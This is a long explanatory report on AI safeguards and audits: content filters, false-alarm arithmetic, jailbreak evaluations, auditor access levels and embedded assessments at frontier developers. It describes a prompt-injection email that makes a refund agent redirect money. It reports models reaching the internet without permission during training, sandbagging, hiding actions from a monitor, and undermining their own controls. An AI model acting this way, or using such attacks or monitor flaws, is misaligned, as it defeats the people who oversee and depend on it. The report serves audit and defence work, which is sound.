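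Neither would have helped much against the white-text email. A polite instruction to refund a different card contains no violence or hate speech, so "safe" is the correct label. Meta publishes a separate classifier, Prompt Guard, to detect injected instructions. A vendor that says it "uses Llama Guard" may be truthfully describing a safeguard that works but isn't designed to detect them.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy written by the user and label text under it, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The vendor could write "flag any email that asks for money to go to an account other than the one that paid" and change the wording the same day, without training anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for developers who have few training examples, and for work where a good explanation matters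 more than speed.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model got 46.3% right on OpenAI's own test, against 43.2% for GPT-5. The test covers several policies, so a vendor with one simple policy may do better, but the score doesn't justify leaving the model unsupervised. TechInformed notes that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still beat the model on some complex risks, and that delay and computing cost may prevent a company from running it all the time. An auditor can read the model's written reasoning to spot a misread policy, though a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model decided for that reason.

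NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a framework that applies developer-written rules at set points, such as when a message arrives, before the agent uses a tool, and before a reply goes out. A rule can call a classifier like Llama Guard. For the refund agent, the most valuable rule is the one that runs just before the payment tool. If that rule compares two account numbers, an auditor can check it by reading the code. If it uses a language model to decide whether the refund "looks suspicious", the auditor has to test it.

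Small firms can't easily keep all of this up to date. In February 2025, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up a $27 million non-profit, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), to build shared moderation software, policy templates and test data, according to Maginative. ROOST also helped write OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw, which protects a vendor if its supplier changes plans. But the model, like an encryption library, still needs people to maintain it. A filter that nobody has updated for a year will run without errors while fraudsters learn to word their messages to get past it.

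### Limits on what the agent can do

A filter has to judge what a message means, and it will sometimes be wrong. Other safeguards limit the damage when that happens. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. If the refund agent's account can only return money to the card that paid, a fraudster can't redirect a refund, whatever they write in the email. The drawback is that honest customers who have cancelled their card have to wait for a member of staff.

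A sandbox can contain a deployed agent as well as one under test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a mild version, in which the agent runs code in a terminal with limited network access. Human approval catches harmful actions that a reviewer recognises, but it has the weaknesses that the £150 rule showed. Logs don't prevent harmful actions by themselves, but without them an auditor can't tell whether the other safeguards worked.

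These limits are easier to audit than a filter if software enforces them, but many exist only as sentences in an agent's instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote into the instruction file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, because it accepted many matches that human reviewers rejected. Auditors should therefore be suspicious of software that maps a company's policies to its controls and reports how many policies are covered.

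| Safeguard | What it can stop | Main cost | Who keeps it up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Messages in set categories of harmful content | A second model reads every message | Meta, Google |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text that breaks a policy the company writes | Delay, and a graphics card with 16 GB of memory for the smaller model | OpenAI for the model, the company for its policy |
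| NeMo Guardrails | Steps that break a written rule | Engineering time, and delay when a rule calls a model | NVIDIA for the framework, the company for its rules |
| Least privilege | Payments and data access outside the agent's job | Staff handle the exceptions | The company |
| Sandbox | Damage beyond a closed environment | The agent loses access to some useful sites and tools | The company or its cloud provider |
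| Human approval | Harmful actions that a reviewer recognises | Staff time and waiting customers | The company |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but staff can trace what happened | Storage, and care with customers' data | The company |

### Ten false alarms for every attack

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

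- Of the 1,000 malicious requests, the filter catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it flags 9,990.
- It raises 10,940 flags in total, and 950 of them, or about 9%, are right.

Most flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 365 hours, which would occupy two to three full-time employees if the million requests arrive in a month. Blocking every flagged request automatically would avoid this expense, but it would also block 9,990 harmless requests.

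An auditor should test the review team by slipping known attacks into the queue and counting how many the reviewers recognise. The team can't be judged by its overall accuracy, because a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 91% of the time.

| Case | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The filter catches 99% of attacks | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
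| The filter wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Only 0.01% of requests are malicious | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate changes the reviewers' workload far more than raising the catch rate does. Network security teams have the same problem on a larger scale. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention*, a 2026 paper, calculates that a 5.5% false-alarm rate on 50,000 connections an hour produces about 2,750 false alerts an hour.

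With 20,000 emails a month and the original rates, the retailer would get only about 219 flags, which one employee could review in a day. The filter would also miss one hostile email a month, and for that one the retailer has to rely on the limit in the payment software.

Large developers reduce false alarms by using filters in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes anything doubtful to a more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says GPT-5.6 has a similar arrangement. In the example of a million requests, a second filter that cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correctly flagged attacks would leave about 1,900 flags, of which 47% would be right. It would also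 raise missed attacks from 50 to about 98.

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. The retailer's fraud filter is unlikely to have such a low rate. Anthropic's system screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers make, whereas a dishonest refund request looks much like an honest one.

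### How an auditor checks a filter

An invoice or an installation record shows only that the vendor once had the filter. To find out whether it runs, the auditor sends a harmless test message through every route a customer can use and looks for it in the filter's log. Antivirus testers do this with the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. AI filters have no widely accepted counterpart, so the auditor has to arrange a test message with the vendor.

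The auditor can also compare totals. If the agent answered 20,000 emails last month and the filter recorded 18,600 decisions, 1,400 emails bypassed the filter. The auditor should also switch off the filter in a test copy to see what the agent does. The agent ought to stop or hand its work to staff, but a vendor keen to avoid interruptions may have set it to continue unfiltered.

Next, the auditor compares the live filter with the one that the vendor tested. The model file is easy to check, because a digital fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it. The threshold is just as important to check, because a vendor could test ShieldGemma with a strict threshold and relax it later after customers complained. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the written policy is also part of the safeguard, so adding a sentence to the policy creates a different filter. Changing how long the model reasons also creates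 a different filter, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lets users set this to low, medium or high.

The auditor also has to ask what the vendor counted as a block. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a single run in which the defence caught 94.77% of malicious records and wrongly stopped 11.70% of harmless ones, if records referred for further checks count as blocked. If only outright refusals count, those figures fall to 0.80% and 1.51%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 94.77% beside the 1.51%, although no single way of counting produces both. The paper recommends publishing how many records ended in each outcome, which the vendor can do with data it already has.

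A filter that passed a public test may still fail on the retailer's own messages. To measure false alarms, the auditor can run the filter on live emails without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did before reporting its rate of 0.05%. Missed attacks are much harder to find in live traffic. In the example of a million requests, the unflagged ones include 50 attacks, or about one in 20,000, which is too few to find by reading a sample. The auditor therefore has to plant attacks written to resemble the retailer's real emails.

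*RuntimeTickets* (2026), a paper on security for add-on skills that agents use, measures both kinds of error and the share of runs in which the legitimate task gets done. Without this third measure, a refund agent that never paid anyone would look perfectly secure, and an auditor would not see that it fails to do its job.

Customers' messages also change over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested software that raises an alarm when live traffic drifts from what a filter normally receives. Across four classifiers, the software detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the streams where nothing had changed. It did better with Llama Guard (95.0% detected, 3.0% false alarms) than with ShieldGemma (92.5% and 8.0%).

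An alarm of this kind doesn't always mean that the filter needs retraining. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), 21 of 100 episodes required retraining, while a small add-on handled the other 79 without changing the classifier. Both remedies change how the safeguard makes decisions, so the auditor should ask for new test results after either one.

Finally, somebody has to act on the flags. The auditor picks some from the past few months and follows each from the alert to the decision and any repair. A fixed deadline makes this easier to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts an internal process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. An auditor could test such a deadline by planting an alert on a Sunday night and timing the response.

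All of this relies on accurate logs. *RuntimeTickets* includes a simple test for tampering, in which the researchers alter, shorten or swap stored records and count how often the checking program still accepts them. An auditor can run the same test on a copy of the vendor's log.

### What recent safeguard evaluations found

Most published evaluations test the safeguards that frontier developers put around their own models. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

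The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the effort required varied greatly. AISI compared how long an expert needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new method.

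The protection was also uneven within a single company's products. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI reported that breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters around it. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, so a retailer that buys the most capable model doesn't necessarily get the best safeguards.

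In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four flagship models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
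|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI proposes its test as a minimal standard. It argues that a model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use and have publicly described, but that a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. That caution is sensible even when none of the 1,000 random attacks succeeds, because FAR.AI's toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations. If the attacks were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, could still work.

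The comparison also shows that a newer version is not reliably harder to jailbreak. On biological topics, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

Published defences often weaken when testers adapt to them, but FAR.AI's standard leaves attacks that adapt to the model's responses to future versions. Anthropic's evaluation was more demanding, although the company was testing its own product. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and nobody got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Paid testers had also failed to do this with an earlier version, but experts outside the programme succeeded against it with considerable effort and automated tools.

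The counts in such tests are often small. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 test queries against Anthropic's older system and 2 in 226,000 against its replacement, which they describe as 2.2 times fewer per attempt. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. A later version had 5 in 569,000, also below the old rate, so the improvement is probably real, but the counts are much too small to support a figure as precise as 2.2.

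OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. A developer should always report both results together, since a model can look secure just by refusing more often. OpenAI repeats attacks that worked in earlier rounds of testing, to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, and then runs new ones. Outside testers have also helped developers repair safeguards. AISI says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

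Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Unlike a separate filter, this protection stays in the model when someone downloads it. In October 2026 AISI reported that the method worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo the protection.

### How mature ready-made safeguards are

Ready-made safeguards are already in use. Large developers run filters on live traffic, and smaller firms can download several for free. But each company chooses its own thresholds, policies and definition of a block, so a 95% catch rate at one firm can't be compared with the same rate at another. FAR.AI's minimal standard is a first attempt at common rules, and so far it covers only weapons and cyberattacks.

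Auditors already know how to check the limits around the model, because these are ordinary security controls, but auditing a filter is still mostly experimental. The individual checks are simple, but there is no widely accepted procedure for deciding which attacks to plant, how many, or what share the filter may miss.

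## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can plant test attacks or read a filter's log only if the company allows it. How much access the auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check that no email can redirect a refund, the auditor needs a copy of the agent, its settings and the payment records. To check that a frontier developer is not secretly training a dangerous model, the auditor needs an account of how all the developer's computers have been used.

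### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access also shows some of what happens in between, such as the system's hidden instructions, its filters' decisions or the model's written reasoning. White-box access covers the model's weights and its internal activity while it runs, and usually includes the right to train the model further. Authors differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, list the model's reasoning and its numerical scores for each possible next word alongside black-box access.

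Black-box testing would show that the white-text email gets the refund agent to pay out money. With grey-box access, the assessor could find out why by reading the refund rules in the agent's instructions and the reasoning in which the model disregarded them. White-box access would add little, and the vendor couldn't grant it if it rents the model from a developer over the internet.

Next-word scores can save the assessor a lot of work. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of calling the refund tool at its next step after reading a certain email. The assessor can read that figure from a single run with the scores, but would otherwise have to repeat the step about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund call.

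White-box access matters more for frontier models, where an auditor may need to know whether a model is deliberately underperforming. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, the auditor can train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. The auditor can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, which its written reasoning no longer reveals reliably. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so an auditor with access to them still has to run experiments.

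Assessors also ask for versions of a model that customers never get. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all through its standard API. Testing a version without guardrails shows assessors what the model could do if the guardrails failed, which they can't learn when the public version refuses a request.

Knowing how a product is designed also helps auditors. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn the system's design. The center later found two flaws in the released product that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent, its team succeeded in about half of its attempts.

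### Documents, logs, computing records and staff

An auditor with access only to the model can't learn how the company behaves. The auditor also needs documents, and the most useful is often the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. From policies and safety cases, an auditor can conclude that the company has thought about a risk and has a coherent plan, but needs decision records and logs to determine whether anyone followed it. With samples of the training and testing logs, the auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests and find out whether it published only the flattering results.

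Computing records can reveal work that a company hasn't mentioned. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records show 65 million hours of declared work and 4 million hours of idle time, 3 million hours are unaccounted for, enough to run more than 4,000 chips all month. The cause could be careless bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run, and either would interest an auditor. But the company writes the records, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at the lower levels of assurance will mostly have to trust the company's figures for computing use.

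Interviews show how people make decisions in practice. A release checklist may require a sign-off from the safety team, but only someone on that team can tell an auditor that the request usually arrives an hour before the launch. Staff can also tell auditors where to look. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all.

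For the refund agent, a sensible request would include the agent's instructions and tool permissions, six months of logs, the payment company's own records, and an hour with the person who approves large refunds. Most vendors could provide this without revealing trade secrets. It is harder for frontier developers, because the most important evidence, such as training methods and unreleased models, is also what competitors would most like to see.

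### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor of a frontier developer accepted without verifying. Each level includes the access granted at the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information; written statements by the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | The system has no glaring problem, provided the company's statements are true | Achievable now |
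| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, comparing decisions with policy | In the areas sampled, the company did what it says, unless it set out to deceive | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment would have come to light, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
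| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, short-notice visits | Cryptographic checks, several independent teams, tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering | The company's claims hold even if it has tried hard to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is achievable because it requires no new technology. A small team needs a connection to the model, some documents and answers from the company, and METR and others had already done work of this kind. But the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and the conclusion soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit.

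AAL-3 depends on tools and institutions that were missing when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The auditor would need computing records that prove mathematically which work produced which model, and a way to examine every model without being able to copy it. Somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would have to receive the full report and be able to inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 adds chips that can prove what they are running. This level comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues imagine using it to check an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

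The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though it calls these figures very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Many of the people who drew up this scale would benefit from its use. Three of the listed authors worked for METR, two for Apollo Research, one for Transluce and one for the testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to discount the dates, which depend on large investments starting soon. It doesn't make the levels wrong, and few people outside these organisations have tried to audit a frontier developer. Under the scale, an auditor can rule out deception only at the highest and most expensive levels, and a sceptic may ask whether a cheaper surprise inspection would deter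 more of it.

### What a narrow audit misses

Auditors with little access tend to examine whatever the company finds easiest to show. The earlier refund agent example showed the errors that result, and frontier developers have had similar errors in practice.

A narrow audit can examine only a developer's best-behaved system. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in began before July 2026. The group reports that two months before OpenAI disclosed the incident, models still in training had learned to exploit their training environment and reach the internet without permission. An auditor who tested only the models on sale that spring could have written an accurate, reassuring report that missed this behavior.

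The tested settings can also differ from the ones customers use. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so the model behaves differently from the public version. This is good practice as long as the report gives the settings. Otherwise, readers may take the result as a description of the product and think it more dangerous than it is. It is worse if a company relaxes its settings after the test, because readers may then think the product safer than it is. A careful auditor tests the model both with lowered safeguards and as released to the public, and publishes both results.

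It is a mistake for an auditor to study the product and overlook how the company guards the model's weights. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Testing Mistral's public service would not have revealed that a copy was stored on someone else's machines. An auditor has to ask for a list of every place where the weights are stored, including customers' data centres.

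### What developers have allowed so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and METR published its own assessment of the argument. A review like this can expose weak reasoning and missing evidence, but it can't show much about parts of the company that the report doesn't discuss.

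METR could test more in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had less freedom in what it could say publicly. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR rightly disclosed these terms at the top of the post.

Embedded evaluation goes further, because outside assessors work inside the company and use its internal systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received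 a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators a place inside his company. Krywko reports that the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the offer.

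Less is known about how Anthropic has carried out its offer. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says in passing that Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access, but gives no terms or results. METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it with its ordinary model evaluations.

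OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. A year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. The new agreements also cover training runs, internal use and the company's own tests.

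| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; code, training data, unfinished versions of models; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not for being unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions saved during the run, records of what the model did, monitoring records | Under OpenAI's common rules, which include a disclosure period |
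| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

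Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its specialists will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour, so they will partly be checking their own fixes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that supports the programme but criticises its terms, thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

Apollo has four claims to test, including whether training rewarded subversion and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, risky for security or protected as intellectual property. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential.

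According to thezvi, Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

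Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms on which an auditor gets access. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

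This work had not produced any findings when OpenAI announced it. Transluce's six-week assessment begins in early December, and a second, longer one is due to follow in early 2027. OpenAI and METR also plan a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope.

Critics think the agreements break Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the researchers and sets different terms for each assessor (the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI). METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question, and OpenAI concedes that its agreement with METR is narrower than METR's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can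 read the staff's internal messages. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

The critics are right about the promise, since an employee doesn't need an approved list of colleagues. The agreements also fall short of AAL-2, which includes a look at the company's wider practices, because, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Some of the access to training records is deeper than AAL-1 requires, however. The publication terms have also improved since July, when the evaluators couldn't reveal what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions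 affected a conclusion.

### The case against embedding

Some people with experience of audits think embedding auditors is a mistake even on generous terms. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

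Auditors who work inside a company may grow too close to its staff to judge it impartially. In the summer pilot, two researchers published flaws in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks inside the company, but the lead auditor at AAL-3 would stay for years, leaving far more time for such ties to form. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period, which should at least stop an assessor from joining the company soon after writing a report on it. Rotating the staff would help more, although each new arrival would need weeks to learn the systems. Companies could also have a second team that has never worked on site review the evidence, which costs more but doesn't rely on the on-site auditors to stay impartial.

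The objection to redaction is harder to answer. Chiodo argues that a company has already failed on safety if its first proposal reserves the right to withhold material. But developers have some good reasons to withhold it, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI therefore asks for time to fix what they find before publication, much as software makers do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

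A company barred from removing a finding because it is unfavourable can usually remove it as proprietary instead, since almost any detail about how a frontier model works is proprietary. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that OpenAI's right to limit the published evidence could keep third parties from checking how Apollo reached its conclusions. A board committee that reads the full report is a partial remedy, though the committee belongs to the same organisation.

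If a client withholds evidence without a good reason, a financial auditor qualifies the opinion or refuses to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions, with a fair process for settling disputes. Apollo's right to list the questions it couldn't assess is a mild version of this. It would be stronger if assessors agreed in advance that a missing log counts against the claim it was supposed to support.

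The third objection is that too much access can be as useless as too little. Chiodo says an auditor with a million documents can't get any more done than an auditor with none. Reading a million documents at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours. Apollo's six people have roughly 4,200 working hours in four months, so they could read about a quarter of the documents in that time if they did nothing else.

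Random sampling helps when a problem is common. Suppose an auditor reads 300 documents picked at random from a million. If 1% of the million show staff skipping a safety check, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only five concern a cover-up, the chance of including one is about 0.15%.

Assessors can also use AI models to read documents, and some have already had to. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI agents are still useful for narrowing a million documents to a few hundred, as long as people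 read those and check a sample of what the agents rejected.

An employee who knows what the documents contain is usually the best guide to them. Friendly conversations with employees help auditors find the few documents that matter, but they are also how auditors lose their independence. If OpenAI chooses which employees may talk, auditors are less likely to meet the person who could direct them to the right documents. Employees may also be wary of talking. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over information they shared during an outside collaboration. All three have criticised the November terms.

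### How companies can open up without losing their secrets

Developers worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The simplest protection is to keep the material on the developer's premises. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers, who used laptops that never left the building. But this arrangement lets the company see what its visitors are reading, and it may be able to guess what they are about to find.

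A company can also limit confidential access to part of the audit team. Firms planning to merge already do this with a "clean team", a few people who may read the other firm's confidential files but take no part in business decisions those files could influence. In an AI audit, two specialists could read the training code on site and pass on only their conclusions. Their colleagues would have to trust those conclusions, so the specialists should record which files they read in case a later reviewer wants to repeat the work.

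Controlled computing environments can protect both the auditor and the developer. An auditor can test the developer's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The auditor gets the results but can't copy the weights, and the developer can't see the test questions and train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that weren't in production.

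Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. An auditor working inside the company can do this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two model files, provided they can see which file the live servers have loaded. An outside auditor can instead compare the models' behaviour by sending the same prompts to the test copy and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service.

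Suppose the test copy and the public version of a model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the test copy answers "yes" 62% of the time and the public version 55%. Two identical systems would differ by that much less than once in 500 tries, so the auditor should ask what has changed. A match would be weaker evidence that the versions are the same, because a developer could have altered how the model responds to a handful of dangerous requests without affecting any of those 1,000 answers. The prompts should therefore include some on the subject of the audit.

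### How mature access is

Several developers routinely give auditors access through an ordinary API, with some extra versions of the model and a few internal documents, but each negotiates its own terms. Embedded access is experimental; one pilot, at OpenAI, is complete, and several more are about to start. Transluce has promised to describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. If other auditors do the same, readers will at least be able to compare how much each company let its auditors see.

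## Who audits AI, and who checks the auditors?

An auditor with full access still needs the skill to examine the system and the freedom to report what they find. Today's assessors fall into four groups with different strengths, and a thorough audit of the refund agent would need assessors from at least two of these groups.

### Four groups of assessors

Specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, are best at finding out what a frontier model can do and how it might misbehave. They work in small teams, such as Apollo's six people at OpenAI. METR depends mostly on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, gave $38 million to a joint project by METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that such donations are unpredictable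 and too small to support the whole field.

Audit and certification firms include accountants such as KPMG, security assessors such as Schellman, and certifiers such as BSI and DEKRA. They know how to sample records, interview staff and write a conclusion that will hold up in a legal dispute. The largest have far more staff than any specialist evaluator, but their size doesn't show how many of those people could write a working prompt injection. In AIUC-1 audits, the accounting firms review the evidence and AIUC runs the test attacks.

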